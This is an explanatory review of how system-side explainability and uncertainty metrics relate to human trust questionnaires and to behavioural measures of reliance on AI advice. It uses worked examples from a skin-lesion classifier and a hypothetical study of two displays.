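# How explainability and uncertainty metrics relate to measured human trust and reliance

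## Two kinds of evidence about an AI system

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. To help that person judge the advice, developers often add a confidence score, which should show how likely the advice is to be right, or an explanation, which should show what drove it. Some researchers evaluate these additions by computing metrics from the system's outputs, such as how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Others study the system's users, using trust questionnaires, records of when they follow the advice, and measures of mental effort. A system can score very well on the computed metrics without making its users better at telling good advice from bad.

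A skin-lesion classifier illustrates the difference. In *SkinSplain*, Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues built a web tool in which a neural network examines a photograph of a mole. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) turned its display into a fixed panel for a study with lay users, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). The panel shows the photograph beside a melanoma score from 0 to 100. A higher score means the network's output more strongly favours melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, over an ordinary mole. The panel also shows a reliability score from 0 to 100, which is higher when the image is more like those the network was trained on. Software calculates this score by comparing the network's internal response to the image, layer by layer, with its responses to the nearest training images. The last element is a saliency map, a heatmap over the photograph that marks the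 pixels with the most influence on the output.

These cues can conflict, and Ventura and colleagues chose some cases for that reason. In one, the melanoma score was 98 and the heatmap overlapped by 90% with a human expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was 11. *MelanomaNet* (2025), which describes another such classifier, includes a similar case in which the network identified a melanoma with 100% confidence but a separate uncertainty module flagged the prediction as uncertain.

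With correctly labelled test images, a researcher can compute scores for such a panel from its outputs, without asking or observing users. These scores are system-side measures. They include the network's accuracy and how well the melanoma score ranks images. Katzke and colleagues report a value of 0.95 on a standard measure of ranking, which means that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mole about 95% of the time. A researcher can also check whether stated confidence matches the share of right answers (calibration) and whether the heatmap marks what drove the output (faithfulness). The overlap with the expert's outline is also a system-side measure, because the expert supplied a reference and never used the system.

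No such computation can show whether a user noticed the reliability score, what the user took an 11 to mean, or whether the user then believed the 98. Researchers have to ask users or observe them. Ventura and colleagues asked their participants, for each of 15 cases, how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. Participants also completed a questionnaire about the whole system before and after the cases. These measures are all self-reports, and finding out what the same people would do about a mole on their own arm would require observing their behaviour. Usage records help only in part. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of chatbot conversations preserve what users type next but largely omit their private beliefs and later decisions.

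### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research on AI takes its definition of trust from older research on autopilots and factory control. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. They chose the word "attitude" because they thought that earlier definitions, which treated trust as a willingness to act or as the act itself, mixed trust up with everything else that shapes behaviour, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill. In the psychological framework they adopted, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is therefore something to measure by questionnaire or rating.

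A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs under the conditions in which it is used, and those conditions include the user. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, imagine a classifier that detects melanoma with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a person with light skin and a person with dark skin both require 90% accuracy, the classifier is trustworthy only for the first. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy a user believes the system to be. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) also distinguishes it from actual trustworthiness.

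Reliance is the observed behaviour of adopting the system's advice. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. In their example, operators trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but do not have enough time to switch it on. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of reliance without trust from interviews with eight graduate students. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, explaining, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but the student's case shows that frequent use does not prove trust.

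More reliance is not always better. Under the usual definition, given in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), reliance is appropriate when a person accepts correct advice or corrects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition leads to contradictions. When people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little, yet most of the loss in such experiments comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much. The problem is that the classification of each choice depends on its outcome. Following advice that is right nine times in ten may be the best policy available, but the tenth case still counts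 as overreliance. Guo and colleagues therefore separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. The simpler definition remains the common one, and it is useful as long as readers do not treat every instance of overreliance as a lapse of judgement.

Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's trustworthiness. It differs from the calibration of a confidence score. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also want trust to be specific, so that it changes with the system's capability from one function or moment to the next. In the skin-lesion case, that would mean trusting the network on familiar images and doubting it on unfamiliar ones.

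Researchers use the term loosely. Schlicker and colleagues found that some use it to mean an accurate perception of trustworthiness, while others mean accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which is the same as appropriate reliance. They also doubt that the Lee and See version can be measured, because it is unclear how a degree of trust could equal a property of a system. For example, there is no clear basis for calling a trust rating of 4 out of 5 too high or too low for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. Researchers can more safely test whether trust rises and falls with performance.

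### From a system property to a decision

A property of an AI system affects the user's decision through several steps. The interface turns the property, such as unreliability on unfamiliar images, into a cue. The user interprets the cue, which raises or lowers trust. Trust influences reliance, and reliance and the correctness of the advice together determine how good the decision is. Schlicker and colleagues developed the early part of this chain by analogy with how people judge character. Users have to infer a system's properties from cues, and are sometimes wrong, just as people are when they infer extraversion from talkativeness or colourful clothes.

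Even a user who reads a cue correctly can be misled, because the cue may be a poor guide to the property it is meant to indicate. An image's similarity to the training images is only a proxy for the chance of error, and a network can misjudge an image of a familiar type. Heatmaps have a related weakness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that most explanation methods approximate a complex model with something simpler, and that users have no way to verify the result. Other cues are unrelated to performance. Developers can give a system a human-like manner whatever its abilities, and *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns that such cues shape trust judgments without reflecting what the system is like. Users may also lack relevant information, and few ever learn how good the training data were.

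Even a valid cue may not help users. They may overlook it under time pressure, or the designer may have put it behind a link that hardly anyone opens. Someone who sees a reliability score of 11 could mistake it for an 11% chance of cancer. Checking also takes effort, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people should be expected to sometimes skip verifying an explanation if it takes about as much work as doing the task by hand.

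Two users who read a cue identically may still trust the system to different degrees. Some people are readier than others to trust machines in general, and people's standards differ. In an example from Schlicker and colleagues, a novice might be content with a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who already does better than that would want 95%. Other factors can then keep trust from leading to reliance. A patient may trust the classifier and still see a dermatologist because the consequences of a missed melanoma are too serious.

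Finally, relying on advice does not guarantee a better decision. Advice does not improve the answer of a user who would have been right without it, and it does harm if it leads that user to switch to a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will make good decisions on average without distinguishing right advice from wrong, and will have no protection when the system fails.

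A study that measures only the two ends of the chain is hard to interpret because the chain can break in so many places. If a more accurate reliability score doesn't change users' decisions, they may have missed it, misread it, or believed it but based their decisions on something else. Measuring the steps in between narrows down the possible explanations. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* describes one such test, in which the researcher varies the quality of the underlying property and checks whether trust changes with it.

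### The answer-first design

Reliance is difficult to see from a user's answer alone. If a user looks at the panel with the score of 98 and answers "melanoma", they may have followed the network, or they may have thought the lesion looked malignant from the start.

Researchers deal with this by asking each participant twice. In the answer-first design, also called the judge-advisor system, the participant sees the case and answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the advice had an effect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also rated their confidence both times and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted, to make sure they had read its explanation. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed used a sequential protocol.

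Cases where the AI contradicts the participant's own answer matter most. Guo and colleagues point out that a level of reliance cannot be defined when the two agree. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), the researchers gave advice only when it differed from the participant's choice, and told participants so. This saves time, but agreement can make people surer of an answer, rightly or wrongly, and a study that never shows agreeing advice cannot detect that effect.

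Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the advice also changes the situation under study. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) defends the practice by arguing that participants who get the question and the advice together have less reason to engage, which can artificially raise overreliance. Its researchers paid a bonus for correct answers at both stages to keep participants working. But designers also make users commit to an answer first to discourage blind acceptance, as Ventura and colleagues mention. Whether the higher figure from a one-step study is artificial depends on the setting. The answer-first design is realistic for a student who tries a problem before consulting a chatbot, but it may well understate how much clinic staff will rely on a melanoma score that their software displays as soon as the image opens.

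### Evaluation with and without people

Studies also differ in how closely they resemble real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation for explanations, and the same levels apply to confidence scores.

| Level | Who and what | In the skin-lesion case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally-grounded | No people; a computed score stands in for quality | Delete the highlighted pixels and see whether the output changes |
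| Human-grounded | People, often lay people, on a simplified task | Show lay users the heatmap and ask them to predict the network's verdict |
| Application-grounded | People, usually experts, on the real task or part of it | Have dermatologists diagnose patients with and without the panel |

The middle example is a forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. Human-grounded studies cost less than trials with specialists and give the researcher more control, but someone has to show that the simplified task keeps what matters about the real one. Application-grounded studies test the system on its intended task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline for these studies, which is how much a human-written explanation helps another person do the same task.

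Computed scores are the least expensive evidence to collect. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended them mainly for kinds of model that earlier studies with people had validated, but also for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They listed how to choose scores that can stand in for real usefulness as an open problem.

Baer and colleagues report that researchers routinely present higher faithfulness scores as evidence of better explanations, assuming without saying so that users benefit. For users to benefit, an explanation must reflect the model accurately, and that accuracy must help them understand the model. Baer and colleagues write that many studies measure accuracy, but whether it improves understanding remains largely untested.

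Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128 (0.7%) that tested their method on people. The figure is probably too low. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" but not "user study", so they would have missed papers that used only that common phrase. Suh and colleagues reply to doubts of this kind that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five included an evaluation with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

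## What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers mostly measure users' trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. A trust questionnaire, also called a scale, is a list of statements (items) such as "The system is dependable". Users rate each item, often from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings into a score. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) mentions a review that counted 30 such scales, as well as many single questions. A score is useful only if there is evidence that it reflects trust rather than something else, such as familiarity or a good mood.

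### How researchers validate a scale

Validation means collecting that evidence. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) follows the usual steps to validate a scale of how well users feel they can predict what a system will do.

The researchers began with 60 candidate items. Six experts marked the irrelevant or unclear ones, and members of the public restated the rest in their own words, which exposed misunderstandings. Some people said they felt neutral but chose 5 out of 7, so the researchers labeled every point on the scale in words. They then tested twelve items with 200 people and kept six, including "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior."

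The next step is to find the factor structure, or how many different things the items measure. If people who rate a system as reliable also tend to rate it as dependable, both answers may reflect one underlying attitude, or factor. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to infer the number of factors from the correlations among the items, and confirmatory factor analysis to check how closely a proposed structure reproduces those correlations. By common rules of thumb, a structure fits well if its comparative fit index (CFI) is at least 0.95 and its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is below 0.06. With one factor, the predictability scale had a CFI of 0.997 and an RMSEA of 0.045. Schuff and colleagues wrote the items to cover three aspects of predictability, but these correlated at about 0.9, so one average is enough for most purposes.

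Internal consistency is the degree to which items meant to measure the same thing get similar answers. Someone who calls a system reliable should not also call it undependable. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. Its standardised form depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The six predictability items had an average correlation of 0.804, which gives an alpha of 0.96. An alpha above 0.8 counts as good. But alpha also rises with the number of items, and twelve items with an average correlation of only 0.5 reach 0.92, so a high alpha does not prove that a long scale measures a single thing.

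A scale has convergent validity if its scores correlate with measures of related things, as the scores from two trust scales should. It has discriminant validity, also called divergent validity, if its scores can be told apart from measures of other things. A trust score that only tracked the user's mood would lack it. The predictability score correlated at 0.56 with a trust scale, which is reasonable for two related attitudes. But it correlated at 0.86 with an older scale of transparency, understandability and predictability, almost as high as the correlations among its own three aspects, so the evidence that it measures something different from that scale is weaker.

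The last test is sensitivity, which means that scores should differ between a system known to be good and one known to be bad, such as a car that stops for pedestrians and one that does not. Schuff and colleagues showed each participant one of five fictional classifiers, which varied in consistency and in how many examples participants saw. Scores differed clearly for six of the ten pairs of classifiers.

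### The Jian scale

The trust scale that AI researchers use most dates from the 1990s. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed it in a project for the US Air Force, and a journal published it in 2000. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words was related to trust, and 120 other people rated a revised list. More participants compared words in pairs. The researchers then sorted the words into 12 clusters and wrote a questionnaire item for each.

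Five of the items are negative statements that the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded manner or will have a harmful outcome, or that the user is suspicious or wary of it. The other seven are positive statements that the system provides security, has integrity, is dependable or is reliable, or that the user is confident in it, can trust it or is familiar with it. Users rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

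Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because words' average ratings for trust and for distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. This correlation shows that people do not associate trust-related words, such as "honesty", with distrust. It does not show that a person who trusts a particular system has no distrust of it.

The scale's original validation was limited. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, hosted by George Mason University, found that the journal paper met 6 of their 13 criteria. The paper does not define trust, reports no test of reliability or validity, and leaves unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’* that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. An average slightly above the midpoint of 4 is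 therefore poor evidence that users trust a system.

The item on familiarity is especially doubtful. The students had judged familiarity unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept the word because earlier questionnaires had used it. When McGrath and colleagues tested the scale on descriptions of AI systems, this item had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale, between 0.33 and 0.39.

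### Trust and distrust as two scores

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. When it failed, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or the chatbot made mistakes such as stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants rated all 12 items after each video, with the word "AI" in place of "system".

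A one-factor model fitted the answers badly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), but its RMSEA was still well above the usual limit. Trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70. Positive feelings were associated with higher trust (0.41) but only weakly with lower distrust (−0.17).

The trust and distrust scores both passed the sensitivity test. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.31 for the good chatbot and 4.81 for the bad one. The contrast was extreme, though, since the bad chatbot also said that the sky is brown. A scale that detects such failures may still fail to detect the difference between a well-calibrated confidence score and a poorly calibrated one.

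Many earlier studies reversed the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, then averaged all 12 items. Scharowski and colleagues advise against this. The invented example below shows what the average can hide.

| User of a chatbot | Trust (7 items) | Distrust (5 items) | Distrust reversed | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with no opinion yet | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.67 |
| Regular user who likes its poems but double-checks its references | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.67 |

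A newcomer with little basis for any judgement can get the same single score as a regular user who has formed both strong trust and strong distrust. The single score can also hide the effect of a design change. If a new uncertainty display raises trust by 1 point and distrust by 1.4, because users now know both when the system is good and when to be careful, the single score does not change.

The two factors may partly result from wording. People sometimes misread or skim over negative statements, which alone can make those items cluster. McGrath and colleagues also found two factors but kept the single score, partly because alpha for the whole scale was 0.94. That argument is weak, because 12 items with an average correlation of about 0.55, roughly what they observed, reach that alpha whether they form one group or two. The wording problem is more serious, and data from the Jian scale can't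 show whether wording causes the split, because all the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive. Reporting two scores is still safer, because readers can calculate the single score from them but not the reverse.

### Alternatives to the Jian scale

Some newer scales divide trust into more parts. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* describes a scale with six parts: ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. Existing scales correlated with global trust but less with the specific parts, especially vigilance. A researcher who uses only an older scale could therefore miss a change in how watchful users are, even though confidence displays are often meant to produce that change.

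The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton, Porter and colleagues published in 2020, has one part on understanding ("I understand the system's limitations") and another on performance ("The system performs consistently"). Researchers should report the parts separately, since a user who understands an unreliable system well is likely to score high on understanding and low on performance.

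In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) gave 294 people a simulated sorting assistant that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. After the first round, scores on the TOAST trust questionnaire had fallen for the worse assistant and held steady for the better one, as expected. In the second round, participants had to accept or refuse help for four decisions at once, and scores fell in both groups although neither assistant had changed. Evidently, a study's procedure can also affect trust scores. The final scores did not correlate with reliance.

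McGrath and colleagues cut the Jian scale to three items so that it could be used repeatedly. The items cover how confident users are in the AI, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. This short form, the S-TIAS, separated good from bad assistants at least as well as the full scale. It also predicted people's stated intention to follow the advice, although those people had only read descriptions of an assistant. It has no distrust items, so it cannot show distrust rising while trust stays the same.

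Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, developed a scale to measure emotional trust as well as judgements of competence. Users rate the AI between opposites such as "unreliable" and "reliable" (cognitive trust) or "apathetic" and "empathetic" (affective trust). In one experiment, a more caring manner made a clear difference to overall trust only when the chatbot's answers gave little reason for cognitive trust. The scale needs more testing. The paper reports a good fit for two factors, but its degrees of freedom (494) match a model of the 33 original items, not the 27 retained.

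The predictability scale measures a belief that may support trust, not trust itself. Schuff and colleagues tried it on a program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. After seeing examples, 200 people predicted how the program would classify new sentences, a task called forward simulation, and then filled in the scale. Adding random noise to the program made their predictions worse but did not lower their predictability scores. Heatmaps led to higher scores than bar charts of the same information, but not to better predictions. Overall, the correlation between the score and the share of correct predictions was 0.05. A more elaborate statistical model found a modest link, but the scale cannot replace forward simulation.

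| Scale | Items | What they cover | People in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | Trust (7) and distrust (5) | 1,485 |
| S-TIAS | 3 | Confidence, reliability, trust | 182 and 180, about half of whom used the short form |
| TAIS | 30 | Six parts, including vigilance | 883 and 1,204 |
| TOAST | 9 | Understanding (4) and performance (5) | Military-affiliated and civilian samples, then 294 |
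| Cognitive and affective trust | 27 pairs | Cognitive (18) and affective (9) | 151, 44 and 168 |
| Perceived predictability | 6 | Feeling able to predict the system | 200 and 200 |

Other recent scales have narrower purposes. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) presents 16 items for people without expert knowledge. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) covers health advice. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) includes perceived risk as one of four dimensions and reports measurement invariance across national and gender groups, meaning the items work the same way in each group. Without such evidence, a difference in average trust between two countries may only reflect differences in how people read the questions.

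### Satisfaction with explanations

Studies of explanations often use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Its eight items cover qualities such as whether an explanation is detailed, complete and useful. The scale has had some psychometric validation, despite its reputation for lacking it. Its developers checked its content and internal consistency, and had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations. They called this last check a test of discriminant validity, but in the terms used here it is a test of sensitivity, and eight people are too few to establish much. No factor analysis of the scale appears to have followed, so it is unclear whether the eight items measure one thing.

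Researchers still use this questionnaire, for example in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), where the final item states that the explanations "allow me to judge when I should and should not trust it". Agreement shows that users feel able to make this judgement, but finding out whether they can requires testing their judgements.

### Scores for the system and ratings for each case

Most of these scales produce a global score for a user's attitude to the whole system. Participants in the skin-lesion study instead gave a rating after each of 15 photographs. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* presents trust in a situation as separable from general trust. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. When Scharowski and colleagues gave people situational scales and the Jian scale after a single video, situational trust and Jian trust correlated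 at 0.85. People who have seen a system in only one situation have little else to base a general opinion on.

Researchers should pair a global trust score with measures that also describe the whole system, such as accuracy, calibration over a test set or the average faithfulness of its explanations. Each measure has one value per system, so a study of a single unchanged system cannot show whether trust varies with that measure. Researchers have to compare versions of the system, for example by giving one group well-calibrated confidence scores and another group inflated ones.

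Trust ratings for each case can be compared with values that vary by case, such as the confidence score, the reliability score or the faithfulness of each heatmap. They can also show whether users trust right answers more than wrong ones. If half the answers are right, a user who rates every right answer 6 and every wrong one 2 has the same average as a user who always answers 4, but only the first can tell good advice from bad. A global score can miss this difference, and in the skin-lesion study it hardly changed.

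Long questionnaires are hard to repeat for every case. For 15 cases, the full Jian scale would require 180 answers, the S-TIAS 45 and a single question 15. Long questionnaires also interrupt the task and may change how people use the system. A single question is more practical, but Schuff and colleagues point out that researchers can't estimate how closely an untested question reflects the underlying attitude. Checking it against a longer scale first reduces this problem.

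### Choosing a scale

The choice of questionnaire should depend first on the system property under study. For a confidence score that varies from case to case, researchers should rely mainly on a short rating after each case, and can add the Jian scale, with its two separate scores, at the end. If an explanation is meant to improve understanding, the predictability scale or the understanding part of TOAST fits better, and either should be paired with a forward simulation. For a chatbot with a warm manner, affective items can show whether trust is rising for reasons unrelated to accuracy. TAIS is suitable when researchers need to know which aspect of trust has changed and have time for 30 items.

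Researchers should leave a validated trust questionnaire unchanged, because even small changes can affect what it measures. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of such questionnaires. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for instance, used a German version of a trust scale without its item on security. Researchers who change a scale should test its factor structure again. If the sample is too small for that, Scharowski and colleagues recommend sharing the data so that others can combine it with data from similar studies.

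## How reliance is measured from behaviour

Researchers measure what users do with advice by counting decisions, and the result depends heavily on which decisions they count. In a hypothetical answer-first study, users make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a photograph shows a melanoma. The AI is right in 700 of them, and the users' first answers are right in 600.

| User's first answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Switches with display A | Switches with display B |
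|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 420 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 280 | 150 | 228 |
| Right | Wrong | 180 | 96 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Both displays give the same advice. Display B might differ only in having a confidence score that separates right advice from wrong more clearly. Users switch answers only when the AI disagrees with them, so on a yes-or-no question they never switch when both they and the AI are wrong, because both have given the same answer.

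### Agreement and switching

The crudest measure is the agreement rate, the share of users' final answers that match the AI's. In the example, users agree with the AI from the start in 540 cases and switch to its answer in another 246, so the agreement rate is 78.6% with either display. It would still be 54% if users ignored the AI completely.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often doctors agree with a diagnostic AI can be a misleading measure of how much they rely on it. Radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI in 71% of cases, and orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in 72%. But the radiologists had changed their answer in only 6% of cases, compared with 24% for the orthopaedists.

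The switch rate is the share of cases in which the user adopts the AI's answer, out of those where the two initially disagree. With each display, users switched in 246 of 460 such cases, or 53.5%. Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which gives 24.6% for the same behaviour, so a switch rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

When the answer is a number, users can also move part of the way. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

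weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Weight of advice is the absolute change in a user's estimate divided by the absolute difference between their first estimate and the advice. A user who first puts the chance of melanoma at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.75. Because the formula uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the change. A user who moves away from the advice, from 20% to 10%, scores 0.25, the same as a user who moves towards it, from 20% to 30%.

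None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. Displays A and B score the same on all of them, but final accuracy is 65.4% with A and 81.0% with B.

### How much users rely and how well they choose

Guo and colleagues start from the same count as the switch rate but give it a standard for comparison. They define the reliance level as a conditional probability:

reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the user's first answer)

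In the example, the reliance level is 0.535 with both displays. To judge whether that is too high or too low, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the user's first answer and the AI's advice, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The appropriate reliance level is the share of disagreements in which this decision-maker picks the AI's answer. Users overrely if their level is higher and underrely if it is lower. Overreliance and underreliance describe a pattern over many cases, not a single decision.

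Users can have exactly the right reliance level and still follow the AI in the wrong cases. To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

- The baseline is the score of the user alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of the rational decision-maker.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real users did, but can choose the best cases for it.
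- The actual score is what the users achieved.

They then define two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the performance lost when people follow the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the performance lost when they fail to tell when the AI's answer is better than their own. Discrimination here refers to the user's skill, not to the AI's confidence score.

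In the example, the baseline is 70%, the accuracy of the AI alone. If careful inspection of each case would reveal who is right, the benchmark is 88%, since the rational decision-maker fails only in the 120 cases where both answers are wrong. This decision-maker follows the AI in 280 of the 460 disagreements, a reliance level of 0.609. If limited to 246 switches, the rational decision-maker would switch only when the AI is right and reach 84.6%. The reliance loss is therefore 3.4/18, or 0.19, with both displays. The discrimination loss is 1.07 with display A and 0.20 with display B, so the displays differ only in how well users choose when to follow the AI.

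The result depends heavily on the assumption about the benchmark. If the cases gave no clue about who was right, the best policy would be to take the AI's answer in every disagreement, because the AI is right in 280 of the 460. The appropriate reliance level would then be 1, and 0.535 would be far too low instead of slightly too low. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. The upper limit treats every case as unique, which amounts to assuming perfect knowledge. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and calculate how well someone would do by following the better source within each group.

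Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments shows why it is useful to separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. In one of those experiments, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and the researchers suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust the AI less would have barely improved their results.

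In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark barely exceeded the AI's own score. On such a task, users can add almost nothing to the AI's performance, whichever display they see.

### Two ratios for right and wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a simpler way to bring in correctness. They use one ratio for right advice and one for wrong advice:

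relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to match right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. With display A, RAIR is 150/280, or 0.54, and RSR is 84/180, or 0.47. With display B, RAIR is 228/280, or 0.81, and RSR is 162/180, or 0.90. Schemmer and colleagues treat a score of 1 on both as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a user could detect.

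RAIR and RSR are most informative together. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have an RAIR of about 0.3 and an RSR of about 0.7, and the two will add up to about 1 whatever the percentage. With display A they add up to almost exactly 1, so its users do no better than if they switched at random. With display B they add up to 1.71, which is well above what random switching would produce.

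This check changes the reading of some published results. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, also on fake hotel reviews, people who saw advice without explanations had an RSR of 72%. The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people were mostly just reluctant to switch, since they did so in only 30% of cases when the advice was right (the RAIR) and 28% when it was wrong.

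A single combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people make this distinction. When the AI is right in most disagreements, people can raise the score just by switching to its answer more often. If users in the example switched at random in another 10% of disagreements, they would correct 28 answers and spoil 18.

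The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

Schemmer and colleagues also derive when a user with advice will beat the AI alone. If agreed answers stay as they are, the condition is:

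RSR × (cases where only the user is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

The left side counts the AI errors that the user avoids, and the right side counts the correct advice that the user rejects. With display A, 84 is less than 130, so it would be better to let the AI decide. With display B, 162 is well above 52, so it would be better to let the user make the final decision.

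Both ratios exclude the 540 cases of initial agreement, although the advice can still change a user's confidence in those cases. Campagner and colleagues therefore include them in a broader score of their own, which counts agreement as beneficial if it makes a user more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. The score requires a confidence rating before and after the advice.

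### Automation bias and conservatism bias

A research group that includes Federico Cabitza of the University of Milano-Bicocca expresses the same behaviour as odds. Automation bias compares how often wrong advice misleads users with how often they resist it. Conservatism bias, which Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias, compares how often users reject right advice with how often they accept it. With N as the number of all decisions, the formulas are:

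automation bias = [misled / (N − misled)] / [resisted / (N − resisted)]

conservatism bias = [rejected / (N − rejected)] / [accepted / (N − accepted)]

Like the two ratios, the four counts include only cases of initial disagreement. With display A, users follow wrong advice 96 times and resist it 84 times, which gives an automation bias of 1.16. A value of 0 means that users never follow wrong advice, and a value of 1 means that they follow it as often as they resist it, which corresponds to an RSR of 0.5.

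| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Reliance level | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Relative AI reliance (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Relative self-reliance (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.90 |
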